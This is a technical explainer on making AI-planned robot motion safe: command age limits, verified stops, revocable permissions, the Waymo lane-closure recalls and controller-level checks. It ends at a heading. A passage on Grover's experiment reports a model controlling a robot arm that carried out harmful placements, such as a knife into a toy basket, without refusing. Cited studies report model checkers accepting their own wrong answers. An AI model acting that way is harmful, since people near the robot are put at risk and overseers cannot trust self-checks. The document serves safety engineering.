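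The simplest arrangement is to use a single clock. The robot attaches the capture time to each image, the server copies that time unchanged into its reply, and the controller compares it with the robot's clock. The server's clock then has no effect on the result.

If the server supplies the time stamp, the controller has to allow for the difference between the two clocks. Computers commonly estimate this difference by exchanging messages and assuming that each direction takes half the round trip. When one direction is much slower, the estimate can be wrong by up to half the round trip. On the example arm's connection, the network round trip takes 250 ms, so the error could reach 125 ms, which is longer than the whole window at full speed.

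With an allowance e for clock error, the controller executes a command only if

age + e ≤ W

At 0.25 m/s, for example, an allowance of 20 ms shortens the usable window from 0.48 to 0.46 s. The allowance must also cover any delay between the camera's exposure and its time stamp, which was 17.7 ms on the robot in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*. The controller should refuse commands time-stamped in the future, as Dwedar and colleagues' rule does, because a future time stamp indicates a clock fault.

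Boston Dynamics' *Using the Timesync Service* shows developers how to measure the clock difference and round-trip time between their computer and Spot, the company's four-legged robot. According to the company's *Robot Command*, a computer that has not synchronised its clock gets an error when it sends a command.

When a command draws on several inputs, its age should be measured from the oldest input that could make it unsafe. An incorrect age can also degrade the model's own output. In *PonderPounce* (2026), a slow model supplies a faster one with context and the age of that context. On a set of robot tasks, the system succeeded in 60.8 per cent of attempts when it refreshed the context at every request. When it refreshed the context only between stages of a task, success fell to 22.4 per cent with the true age and to 1.8 per cent when the system labelled all context as 300 ms old. Supplying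 the true age therefore made up for only part of the loss from refreshing less often.

### Sequence numbers and renewal

Even with time stamps, a robot can execute a command twice or execute commands in the wrong order. Peng and colleagues note that answers often arrive out of order over a mobile network, so their robot uses the one with the newest time stamp. A sequence number, which increases by one with each command, lets the controller discard repeated and older commands and detect missing messages. It does not show a command's age, because the next command in the sequence can still be two seconds old.

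*AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks on a four-legged robot that searches for objects. The robot can use each decision only once, even if the attempt to carry it out fails. It rejects a decision if it has moved more than 0.8 m or turned more than 35 degrees since it took the image. When the user changes the goal, the system cancels all earlier requests and motion, however recent they are.

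Such a system should also extend permission to move only after a new observation. If resending an old command reset its expiry time, a faulty program could keep the command valid indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues allow each movement at most 12 s, and waiting for the network never extends this limit. Iqbal applies a similar rule to new plans, keeping the old deadline if the robot cannot finish checking a plan before the scheduled switch.

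Some systems tie permission to an event as well as, or instead of, a time. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the planner needs approval to move the robot, and each approval covers only the current task, action or irreversible operation, such as opening the gripper. *DynaHarness* (2026) gives each command a time-limited permission and a maximum number of steps.

Approvals need time stamps too, because an approval may be out of date before it arrives. When Zhu and colleagues first used a general-purpose model for their safety checks, each check took about 20 s, long enough for a person to walk 32 m. The team switched to faster models that return a score instead of writing text.

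Shraga and colleagues propose recording all of this in a "freshness contract". Each approval would include the action and situation the system checked, the time of the observation, a rule for when the approval expires or must be rechecked, and a suitable fallback.

### Why a watchdog is not enough

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop when no message has arrived for a set time. It detects a broken cable, a crashed program or a lost connection. But it measures only the interval between messages, so it doesn't detect messages that arrive on schedule with old content.

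After the two-second network stall described earlier, for example, the queue delivers one old command every 20 ms. A watchdog with a 100 ms timeout lets the arm move because messages are arriving regularly, but a time stamp from the original image shows the delay immediately.

A frozen camera is harder to detect. If the camera software keeps delivering the last image, the planner keeps producing new chunks from it, and they arrive on time with new sequence numbers. If the software also gives each copy of the image a new time stamp, the age check passes too. The robot needs a frame counter or time stamp from the camera hardware, which stops advancing when the camera freezes.

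If the software checks a command's age only when a message arrives, a lost connection stops the checks, and the robot may continue its last motion. The controller should therefore compare the current command's age with the validity window in every control cycle, and keep a watchdog as separate protection against a lost connection.

Safety fieldbuses, the networks that carry signals such as emergency stops between industrial machines, combine these methods. For example, PROFIsafe numbers its messages and uses a watchdog timer, and CIP Safety uses time stamps. These networks can show that a message arrived intact, in order and on time, but not that the planner based the command on a recent image, unless the message includes the image's capture time and the receiver checks it.

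### Time limits in existing systems

Many robots already stop when a command expires, but their time limits measure different things. Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires every joint command sent to Spot to include an end time, given in the robot's clock time, to prevent "runaway commands". Developers can send new commands 100 to 333 times a second, so each command can expire very soon after it is sent. Spot rejects commands that arrive after their end time or set it too far in the future.

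Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the Spot robot stops if their program fails. A separate watchdog switches off the robot's motor power if any registered computer fails to check in periodically.

The wheeled-robot controller in ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, treats a velocity command as stale after 0.5 s by default. The ROS documentation lists an automatic stop after this time-out as a feature of the controller. The controller can measure a command's age from the time stamp in the message, but that stamp shows the age of the image the planner used only if the planner's software copies the image's capture time into it.

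FFTAI's *Velocity Control* gives a walking robot's velocity commands a default duration of 1.0 s, after which the robot slows to a stop. Its sample program sets 3 s at 0.5 m/s, so a single command moves the robot about 1.5 m. Drones steered by another computer have similar limits. The open-source flight controller PX4 requires at least two messages a second and leaves external-control mode if they stop.

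Zhang and colleagues set different time limits for motor commands, decisions and movements. A motor command lasts 250 ms, so the robot moves at most 7.5 cm per command at its top speed of 0.3 m/s. The decision that leads to the command may be up to 8 s old when the robot accepts it, and the resulting movement may last up to 12 s. The 8 s limit excludes the main planning model's response time, so the image used to plan a movement could be more than 20 s old when the movement ends. A separate camera check can stop forward motion if it detects an obstacle, but it does not measure the obstacle's distance.

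The table shows how far a person walks at 1.6 m/s within each limit:

| System | Limit | Person's travel |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command, Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 s | 0.4 m |
| Velocity command, ROS default | 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
| Velocity command, FFTAI default | 1.0 s | 1.6 m |
| Approved motion, Dwedar and colleagues | 1.5 or 2.0 s | 2.4 or 3.2 m |
| Decision, Zhang and colleagues | 8 s | 12.8 m |

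All of these limits are longer than the example arm's 0.12 s window at full speed, and only the 250 ms limit is shorter than its 0.48 s window at quarter speed. Copying a default from another robot would therefore not protect the person beside this one. Even at quarter speed, the 250 ms limit might not protect them, because it only restricts how long a motor command lasts after the robot's own software issues it, and the planner's image could already be old by then.

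Engineers can use an end time such as Spot's to enforce a hazard-based window, but only if they calculate it from the time the image was taken. If a program sets the end time to half a second after it sends each command, a command based on a two-second-old image still looks valid on arrival. For the example arm at quarter speed, the end time should be 0.48 s after the camera took the image, minus the allowance for clock error, no matter when the program sends the command.

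## Checking that a route is still safe to follow

A mobile robot may need 20 seconds to follow a route down a corridor and through a door. The route might stay good for an hour, but it stops working if someone closes the door after three seconds. A short expiry time makes the robot throw away good routes, while a long one lets it drive at a closed door or a pallet that someone has just moved. The robot therefore also has to compare the route with its surroundings as it goes.

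A safety check cannot cover the whole route at once. In 20 s a person can walk 32 m, so a check that allowed for everything people might do in that time would reject almost every route. Engineers therefore limit the check to the next short piece of the route and a stop that the robot could make at the end of it.

### Verifying the next piece and a stop

Thumm and colleagues apply this method to robot arms. Their software, called SARA shield, repeats the following steps in every control cycle, which lasted 6 ms on their robot:

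1. Take the next piece of the planned motion, one control cycle long.
2. Append a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to rest without leaving the planned path.
3. Calculate all the space that each part of the robot could occupy during the piece and the stop.
4. Calculate all the space that each part of a nearby person's body could occupy over the same period, if it moved at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction.
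5. Compare the two, one short time interval after another. If they never overlap, execute the piece. If they do, execute the most recent stop that passed the check.

The spaces in steps 3 and 4 come from reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a particular time, given where it started and how fast it can move. Nobody can calculate these sets exactly for most systems, so Thumm and colleagues use simple shapes that are certain to contain them, mainly cylinders with rounded ends. A shape that is too large may cause an unnecessary stop, but it cannot make the check miss a possible collision.

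For the example arm at full speed, the check must cover the next 0.4 s, made up of 0.1 s of reaction time and 0.3 s of braking. In that time the person can walk 0.64 m and the tool can move 0.25 m. Adding the position uncertainty and the reach allowance brings the required separation to 1.20 m, as in the separation formula. If the arm instead had to finish a whole one-second chunk, the person could walk another 1.6 m before it stopped.

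The check also accounts for direction. A speed limit that ignores direction must be set as if the arm were moving toward the person. If the tool is moving directly away, its motion adds 0.25 m to the distance between them during the stop, and 0.70 m of separation is enough for full speed. The check compares positions at the same moment, so the arm may also pass through a place that a person could reach only later.

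The controller has to treat doors, pallets and crates the same way as people. If it adds them to its map as soon as a sensor detects them, a crate across the path makes the next check fail, and the example arm stops within 0.25 m. The arm would still hit a crate that someone put down closer than that. It would normally have slowed already for the person carrying the crate, but the check has to include the crate in the space that the person could occupy, because the crate's far edge may reach the arm before the person's hands do.

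### When the planner falls silent

The robot starts at rest, which the method treats as safe. It begins each piece of the route only once it has verified both that piece and a stop to go with it. It therefore always has a stop that it has already checked against everything a person could do before the robot comes to rest.

If the network fails and the example arm receives no more chunks, it can continue its current chunk as long as each piece passes the check. When the chunk runs out, there is nothing left to check, so the arm executes the stop it already holds. The controller doesn't have to detect that the planner has failed. The arm also executes the stop if the planner sends an unsafe command, because a piece that fails the check never runs.

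A slow check does no harm as long as the controller treats a late result as a failure. SARA shield's check took 0.41 ms on average on a laptop processor, well within the 6 ms cycle.

The arm still needs a freshness window for errors that endanger nobody, such as gripping the wrong object.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if people move no faster than the assumed speed. Thumm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for every part of the body, although the standard on protective sensors assumes 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. Over the example arm's 0.4 s, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 0.80 m instead of the assumed 0.64 m, so it could be 16 cm inside the space that the check treats as free.

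The sensors must also locate people within a known error and a known delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, and they expect laser scanners and depth cameras to work too. But if a sensor misses a person, the calculation leaves out the space that person could occupy, and every piece passes. A similar problem occurs on longer routes, where people can step out of doorways or from behind shelves. To deal with this, an engineer can assume that someone is standing at the edge of every area the sensors cannot see, which forces the robot to slow down at blind corners.

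The check relies on the arm stopping as quickly as calculated. If a heavy load lengthened the example arm's stop from 0.3 to 0.4 s, the person would cover another 16 cm and the tool another 5 cm. The check would have to account for the load before the arm moved, because the robot can abandon the rest of its motion but not the stop.

SARA shield also relies on a fixed model of the tables and walls against which the arm could trap someone. If a pallet is moved, that model becomes wrong, and the software might treat a contact as free when the hand is trapped against the pallet. Under the energy limits for a sharp edge and a hand, the example arm could then move at 0.22 m/s when it should move at 0.05 m/s.

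### Allowing contact

A check that forbids every possible contact often stops the arm at a shared bench. SARA shield therefore accepts an overlap between the robot's space and the person's if the robot's energy at that moment would be below the limit for that body part, tool and type of contact. If the energy exceeds the limit in any interval, the whole piece of the route fails the check.

The arm can start a piece at high speed if its stop would slow it enough before the person could touch it. Suppose the example arm could touch only a person's chest, for which the contact limit was 0.54 m/s. Slowing from full speed to 0.54 m/s takes 0.14 s, compared with 0.3 s for a complete stop, so the arm could keep moving at full speed until the person was 0.90 m away instead of 1.20 m. Like the earlier contact limits, this calculation counts only the arm's own speed at contact.

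Thumm and colleagues compared contact rules by replaying recordings of six people working beside a stationary arm. The same recordings show how much each part of the method adds. For each rule, the table gives the share of its unrestricted motion that the simulated arm completed with a blunt tool, and whether the rule is provably safe on the assumptions above.

| Rule | Motion completed | Provably safe |
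|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 65% | No |
| Verified stop, no contact allowed | 59% | Yes |
| Verified stop, every contact treated as clamped | 82% | Yes |
| Verified stop, free and clamped contact distinguished | 93% | Yes |

Replacing the fixed zone with a verified stop accounts for most of the gain. Allowing gentle contact adds another 23 percentage points. The last step, from 82 to 93 per cent, is harder to interpret because Thumm and colleagues list the same energy limits for free and clamped contact with blunt tools. With sharp tools, whose limits do differ, the two results were almost the same as with blunt tools.

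People might behave differently beside a moving arm, so the team also tested two of the rules on a real robot arm. The arm completed 94 per cent of its motion when contact was allowed and 56 per cent when it was forbidden, close to the simulated results.

The team checked the energy of free collisions by driving the arm into pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg and measuring how high they swung. No pendulum gained more energy than the limit set for the arm. At higher speeds the pendulums gained much less, possibly because some energy was lost in the impact. If so, the arm carried more energy than the pendulums gained, and the result is weaker evidence for the limits than it seems.

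### Permission that the system can withdraw

A robot may need to stop following a route even when the path is clear, for example because a user has changed the goal or a supervisor has closed an aisle. Engineers can handle such changes by making movement depend on permission that the system grants and can withdraw.

*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the software of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A language model plans the route and a VLA turns it into waypoints. The language model takes 3 to 19 s per decision, which is far too slow to stop the robot for a hazard. A separate program, the runtime, therefore decides which operation may move the robot and gives each permission a version number. Every motion command carries the version number of the permission it was issued under.

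Suppose the robot is following a route under version 7 when its laser sensor detects a hazard. The runtime immediately withdraws the permission, raises the version number to 8 and sets a stop flag. A filter on the robot rejects any command that still carries version 7, even a waypoint that the VLA calculated a tenth of a second ago and that is next in sequence. A check of only the time stamp and sequence number would let that waypoint through. The stop flag stays set until the system clears it. Even then, the robot needs fresh sensor data and a new permission before it can move.

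Zhou and colleagues compared four versions of the runtime. The versions handled hazards either immediately or at the next regular control step, and ran the planner and the VLA either in turns or at the same time. Each version went through 30 trials in which a soft obstacle entered the robot's protected area. In 30 more trials, the team sent an outdated command again during or after a stop.

| Hazards handled | Planner and VLA | Missed stops | Time to halt, 95th percentile | Outdated command accepted |
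|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the next control step | In turn | 7 of 30 | 1.84 s | 8 of 30 |
| At the next control step | Together | 5 of 30 | 1.31 s | 6 of 30 |
| Immediately | In turn | 2 of 30 | 0.42 s | 3 of 30 |
| Immediately | Together | 0 of 30 | 0.18 s | 1 of 30 |

Handling hazards immediately made the larger difference. A person walks 2.9 m in 1.84 s but only 0.29 m in 0.18 s. The samples are small, though, and a system that misses one stop in ten would still complete 30 trials without a miss about 4 per cent of the time. The rule should have blocked every outdated command, but one got through in the best version, so the software did not always apply the rule as written.

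The planner can also review the route, which helps the robot reach the right place, but these reviews are too infrequent to protect people along the way. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues had the language model check the VLA's progress every 16 steps. The robot's average final distance from its goal fell from 3.8 to 2.0 m, while the amount of data the language model processed rose thirteenfold. At 0.78 s per step, the checks are about 12 s apart, long enough for a person to walk 20 m.

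### Movement authority on the railway

Railways have used revocable permission for much longer. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may move only within a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a particular stretch of track up to a stated point. On lines with continuous radio contact, a trackside computer sends the authority after the signalling system has locked the points and found the track clear.

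The basic limit on a train is the distance it has permission to travel. An onboard computer tracks the train's position and speed, calculates where braking must begin, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. If the radio fails, the train gets no further permission and cannot pass the point it was already allowed to reach. Similarly, if a robot arm had permission to move 0.5 m and needed 0.25 m to stop from full speed, it would have to start braking after 0.25 m.

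Time limits are optional. A railway can attach a timer to a section of track ahead of the train. If the timer runs out before the train enters that section, the authority shrinks to the section's start. The railway can also set a maximum time without a radio message and choose whether the train brakes when that time has passed.

The trackside computer can request that a train accept a shorter authority. The onboard computer accepts only if the train can still stop before the new end point. Until then, the signalling system must keep the original stretch reserved. Similarly, the system can withdraw a robot's permission to continue at any moment, but it must leave the robot enough room to complete its verified stop.

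The European Train Control System (ETCS) depends on a signalling system to keep other trains away, and it does not detect a person or a fallen tree on the line. A robot in a shared room has no system that keeps the floor ahead of it clear, so it has to use its own sensors to renew its permission to move every few milliseconds.

### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

On 5 and 6 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

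Waymo attributed similar entries earlier in the year to software errors, not to outdated routes, which at first seem to explain these cases. Its account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US road safety agency. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

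Waymo updated the software by 29 June to improve recognition and to slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. The DMV points out in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the November entries came after these corrections.

The later entries seem to have a similar cause. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about two further recall filings, reports 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In eight, the cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The other three happened after Waymo had restricted where the cars could drive. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. On 20 November Waymo was still working on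 a remedy, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Rechecking the route more often would not have helped a car that failed to recognise the cones. A verified stop might not have helped either, because a closed lane can be empty for a long way and so pass a collision check. For the planned closures in Phoenix, comparing the route with a current list of closures could have kept the cars off the ramp even if they did not recognise the signs, though a lane closed at short notice may not be on any list.

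The second of the November recalls is a closer example of revocable permission. In May, a Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove on without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. A stop flag like the one in *NavGPT-3* would have kept the car stopped, because losing sight of the officer does not clear the flag.

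California now also lets officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars during a public safety incident, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. Any already inside must leave. A car doesn't have to recognise cones or hand signals to comply, but the order has to reach it in time.

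## Where the final check should run

Engineers can check a command in the planner, on the planner's server, on the robot's computer, in the controller or in the drive. In their survey of safe embodied AI, Kim and colleagues sort safety measures by whether they act on the plan, on the motions a model proposes, or on the robot while it moves. There are several separate reasons to put the final check of speed, force and command age in the controller or drive. Earlier checks are still useful, but the robot should not depend on them.

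### Why a planner cannot be its own final check

A planner that reviews its own command uses the same images and training that produced the command. If it mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, it will probably repeat the error when asked whether the route is clear.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves. The models judged wrong answers from six models, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. The result held after allowing for the fact that some models accept more wrong answers than others and some write more convincing ones.

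Using a second model as the checker only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch because their wrong answers were more consistent. As planners improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for another model to detect. These studies tested answers to questions, so they show a tendency but don't measure how often a model would miss mistakes in robot commands.

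An experiment in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) complicates the argument. GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm through software that repeatedly prompted it for the next motion towards the user's goal. The three harmful instructions were to put unlabelled tablets in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused in 15 trials. It completed the harmful task in four and failed in the other 11 only because it handled the objects badly.

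Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. So asking this separately can catch mistakes that arise because the model never considered whether to carry out the instruction. It is much less likely to help when the model has misread the image. The sample is also small, so the true refusal rate could be as low as 80 per cent.

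Even an accurate planner is too slow to limit a collision, because the force on a hand that is free to move peaks within a few milliseconds. A controller that runs every millisecond can at least respond to a speed error before the tool has moved far.

Nobody can test a planner on every scene it might meet. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of operation without one, or 342 years for a single robot, and retraining the planner would restart the count. A speed limiter compares two numbers, so engineers can examine all its possible states. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual solution in robotics, in which an unverified controller normally controls the robot and a verified one takes over when a safety condition is at risk,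 so the protection does not depend on how the unverified controller was trained.

### Commands that bypass the planner

A limit inside the planner applies only to the planner's commands. A technician may move the example arm with a handheld control, and a recovery program may return it to its starting position after a fault. Both can run the motors at full speed without involving the planner.

Faults can also arise after the planner has issued a correct command. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists missed deadlines, lost packets, mismatched time stamps and processors that slow down when they overheat. Any of these can make that command late. A check in the controller covers them all, provided every command must pass through the controller.

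### The interval after an earlier check

The final check could instead run just before each motion starts. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a pouring robot whose language model can issue only a fixed set of commands. A program tests each resulting motion against a model of the scene and passes it on only if the arm can make it without a collision. This catches malformed commands and collisions with known obstacles, but the scene can change after the test.

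D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied how commands in factory software can become outdated before they run. In their example, a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor at an assembly station. The model takes about a second to produce the command, which may then wait for an operator's approval. Meanwhile, another operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still correctly formed, but it would now start a conveyor that someone has deliberately stopped.

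The team separates five moments in the life of such a command:

decision < validation ≤ last check < release ≤ effect

At validation, the software tests whether the command's conditions hold, for example that the line is running and the gripper is open. It tests them again at the last check, then releases the command into the network. The command takes effect when the conveyor starts. The interval between the last check and that moment is unprotected, and no check detects a pause in it.

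A second delay occurs when the check reads a copy of the line's state. The programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs machinery, holds the current state, but other software reads it from a shared database that lags behind the PLC. A check against the database can therefore pass after an operator has paused the line.

D'Agati and colleagues built a checking program called XAIR and ran it in several setups, including a single server, separate software containers with small network delays, a Wi-Fi network, a long-distance connection and two single-board computers. Every 10 ms, an emulated controller ran a cycle, called a scan, in which it read the line's state and carried out waiting commands. The team scheduled every pause in advance, so it knew which commands the system should refuse.

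When the pause was written directly to the database, XAIR's check blocked every command that came after it. The gap between the check and the release was 1 to 2 ms with containers and about 4 ms on the single-board computers. The team also tried checking the conditions and recording the approval in one indivisible step. This established the exact order of approvals and changes but did not shorten the gap.

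The results were much worse when the operator paused the line at the controller, as would happen in a factory. In the container tests, the team compared three ways of handling a command after XAIR had approved it:

| What the controller does | Ran on a line that stayed paused | Pause undone: ran during the pause | Pause undone: ran after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes the command without a check | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
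| Checks that the line is running | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Checks that nothing has changed | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The failure rate of about half in the first row depends on when the team scheduled the pauses, so it is not an estimate of how often a factory would have this problem. The timing of the missed pauses is more informative. With containers, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 ms after the command was submitted. Over Wi-Fi this happened at 20 to 40 ms, and over the long-distance connection from 160 ms up to 200 ms, the longest delay tested. Earlier pauses reached the copy in time for the check, and pauses made after the command took effect were too late to stop it.

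The zero counts for commands on a paused line follow from the design, because a controller that reads its own state and acts on it in the same scan cannot miss a pause in between. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that these tests only confirm that the software works as designed. The measured finding is the interval in which a check on a copy of the controller's state can miss a pause.

A separate test with OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, gave a similar result. About one in six unchecked commands ran on a paused line, while none of the 180 commands tested with each kind of controller check did. The commands only wrote a value to memory and did not move real machinery.

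Suppose the server checks a chunk for the example arm just before sending it. If the return journey takes half of the 250 ms network round trip, the first step moves the arm 140 ms after the check, when a person may have walked 22 cm. The last step runs about 0.85 s after the check, and by then the person could have walked 1.36 m, more than the 1.2 m between them and the arm. If the controller instead checks each step when executing it, the arm moves about 15 ms after the check, and a person walks only about 2 cm in that time.

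### Pauses that someone has undone

A check that the line is running does not detect a stop that ended before the check. If an operator paused the example arm, replaced the workpiece and resumed, a chunk planned before the pause would pass the check and send the gripper towards the old workpiece.

A state version lets the controller reject commands that were approved before the state changed. It is a counter like the permission numbers in *NavGPT-3*, but the controller increases it with every state change. Each command includes the counter's value from when the software approved it. If the line pauses and resumes after approval, both changes raise the counter, so the command's number is out of date and the controller rejects it even though the line is running again.

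XAIR reads the version at validation, after the planner has decided, so it would miss a pause that someone starts and ends while the model is still computing. A robot could detect such a pause by attaching the version to each camera image and having the server copy it into the reply, as with the image's capture time.

Versions can also cause false refusals, because a harmless change increases the counter too. The probability is approximately

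P(false refusal) ≈ λ × Δ

where λ is the number of updates per second that change the version, and Δ is the time between reading the version and comparing it. The approximation holds while the product is small. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the median delay was 8.6 ms. For 20 updates a second the formula gives 17 per cent, and the team measured 14 per cent. At 100 updates a second, the system refused 99 per cent of valid commands.

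Engineers can reduce λ by counting only relevant changes. The container tests compared three choices:

| What increases the version | False refusals with 100 unrelated updates a second | False refusals with a varying pressure signal |
|---|---|---|
| Any update | 64% | 37% |
| A change in a value the command depends on | 0% | 37% |
| A change in whether a condition holds | 0% | 0% |

The pressure readings, recorded from a hydraulic test rig, changed constantly but never crossed the limit in the command's condition, so only the last method avoided refusing good commands. That method requires more work because the database has to re-evaluate conditions at every update. With 1,000 conditions, one version of the database processed only 53 updates a second, and the resulting delay let changes go undetected for longer.

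The same choice arises inside the controller. When its version included three fast-changing variables as well as the line's state, 37 to 100 per cent of valid commands did not run. When the version included only the line's state, the controller refused none of 800 commands.

If the example arm's version included joint positions, which change every few milliseconds, the 273 ms delay would make every command fail. A version that changes only when someone pauses or resumes the arm, say ten times a day, would cause about three false refusals in 100,000 commands.

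The counter must never repeat a number that an old command might still carry. The counter in the team's PLC program went back to zero after a restart and reached its highest number after about 327 seconds. This didn't affect the tests because their commands expired much sooner, but a real installation would need a counter with a larger range that keeps its value through restarts.

The benefit depends on how long commands wait. D'Agati and colleagues used one workshop's production log to measure how often a machine's situation changed between a decision and its execution. After a minute, it had changed for fewer than 1 per cent of decisions, or 14 per cent if the planner always decided as soon as a machine became idle. After an hour, it had changed for between 5 and 43 per cent.

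### What a check in the controller still misses

XAIR enforces the conditions attached to a command, while safety-rated equipment still handles torque limits, collision limits and certified stops. D'Agati and colleagues do not claim that XAIR makes machinery physically safe.

The controller can eliminate the unprotected interval only for state that it controls, such as a pause or a speed setting. For a person's position, it must rely on a delayed sensor reading, so part of the interval always remains. The example arm's reaction time is such an interval, and the separation formula already allows for it.

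A controller can also apply its check correctly to false information. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including a margin. A pallet hides part of the aisle, so only 0.8 m of clear floor is certain, but an old map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut, and a filter for harmful instructions does not block it. The controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. From this example, Or, who heads a company called STATE16, concludes that a separate check should determine whether the evidence about the surroundings is good enough for the proposed motion.

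Some hazards do not appear in a controller's data. A drive can measure speed, torque and command age, but not whether a cup holds boiling water. Slow, gentle motion could still tip the water onto someone's arm or put a knife into a toy basket. Grover's software limited the robot arm's speed and kept it inside its workspace, but these limits stopped none of the harmful tasks.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, tested a way to turn this kind of knowledge into limits. Their system builds a 3D map of labelled objects from camera images, then asks a language model about each object, for example whether a cup of water may pass above a laptop. If the answer is no, the system marks the space above the laptop as forbidden.

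The filter also limits how fast the arm may approach a forbidden region. If h measures how far the arm is outside the region, the arm's motion must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

In one demonstration, α(h) was normally h², but it was h²/4 when the arm carried a cup of water near books, so at the same distance the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast. The filter runs 45 times a second and outputs the permitted motion closest to the one requested.

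People steered a real arm through eight combinations of scenes and held objects, five of which involved hazards of this kind. In those five, with a filter that only prevented collisions, the arm broke at least one limit for an average of 31 to 65 per cent of the time. Adding the language model's limits reduced this to zero in all five.

That zero covers only the hazards that the language model identified. On a separate list of more than 50 limits, the model found 99 per cent of the correct ones, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were correct. The team adjusted its questions to the model until they worked well on this list, so accuracy may be lower elsewhere. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to rules in everyday language, such as "avoid the milk box". It uses a learned filter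 that works directly from camera images, but tests the filter only in simulation.

### Letting the planner tighten limits

These hazards call for judgement upstream, yet the planner is not reliable enough to set the limits alone. The usual answer is that a planner may tighten a limit but never loosen it. For speed, the controller applies

permitted speed = min(controller's limit, planner's limit)

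When a person stands 0.8 m from the example arm, the separation rule permits speeds up to 0.50 m/s. The arm obeys if the planner recognises a cup of boiling water and commands 0.2 m/s, but still moves at no more than 0.50 m/s if the planner mistakenly commands 0.9 m/s.

Brunke and colleagues' filter follows this rule because the language model can add limits but cannot remove the collision limits. The 40 per cent of proposed limits that were wrong could therefore make the arm take detours but could not cause a collision. Any slowdown may be small, since people in a bottle-moving test completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

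XAIR treats conditions in a similar way. A planner can attach its own conditions to a command, and an operator can add compulsory ones that the planner cannot remove. When a planner left out the condition that the line must be running, XAIR released the planner's restart command after every pause. Making the condition compulsory blocked all of these commands.

XAIR passes on a stop command without this approval, even if the command's conditions have changed or the database is unavailable. It then cancels earlier commands for the same machine. In one test, this cancellation reduced the number of restart commands sent after the stop from 238 of 330 to none. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and use their own safety-rated circuit.

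The rule protects against excessive requests from the planner, but not against hazards the planner fails to detect. If it does not recognise the boiling water, the arm moves at 0.50 m/s, a limit that does not account for scalding. Engineers can set a lower limit for every open container, as they would for the sharpest tool within reach. Otherwise, a learned model is the only protection against scalding.

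A lower limit is not always safer. The example arm's gripper needs about 20 N per finger to hold a 2 kg object, so a planner that lowers the force limit to 10 N makes it drop the object. Cutting power can also be dangerous. Some humanoids weigh nearly 90 kg, and a safety engineer quoted in Mint warns that one could fall and crush a person if it lost power. For each limit, engineers therefore have to decide whether raising or lowering it is safer and how far the planner may change it.

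### Safety computers that raise the limit

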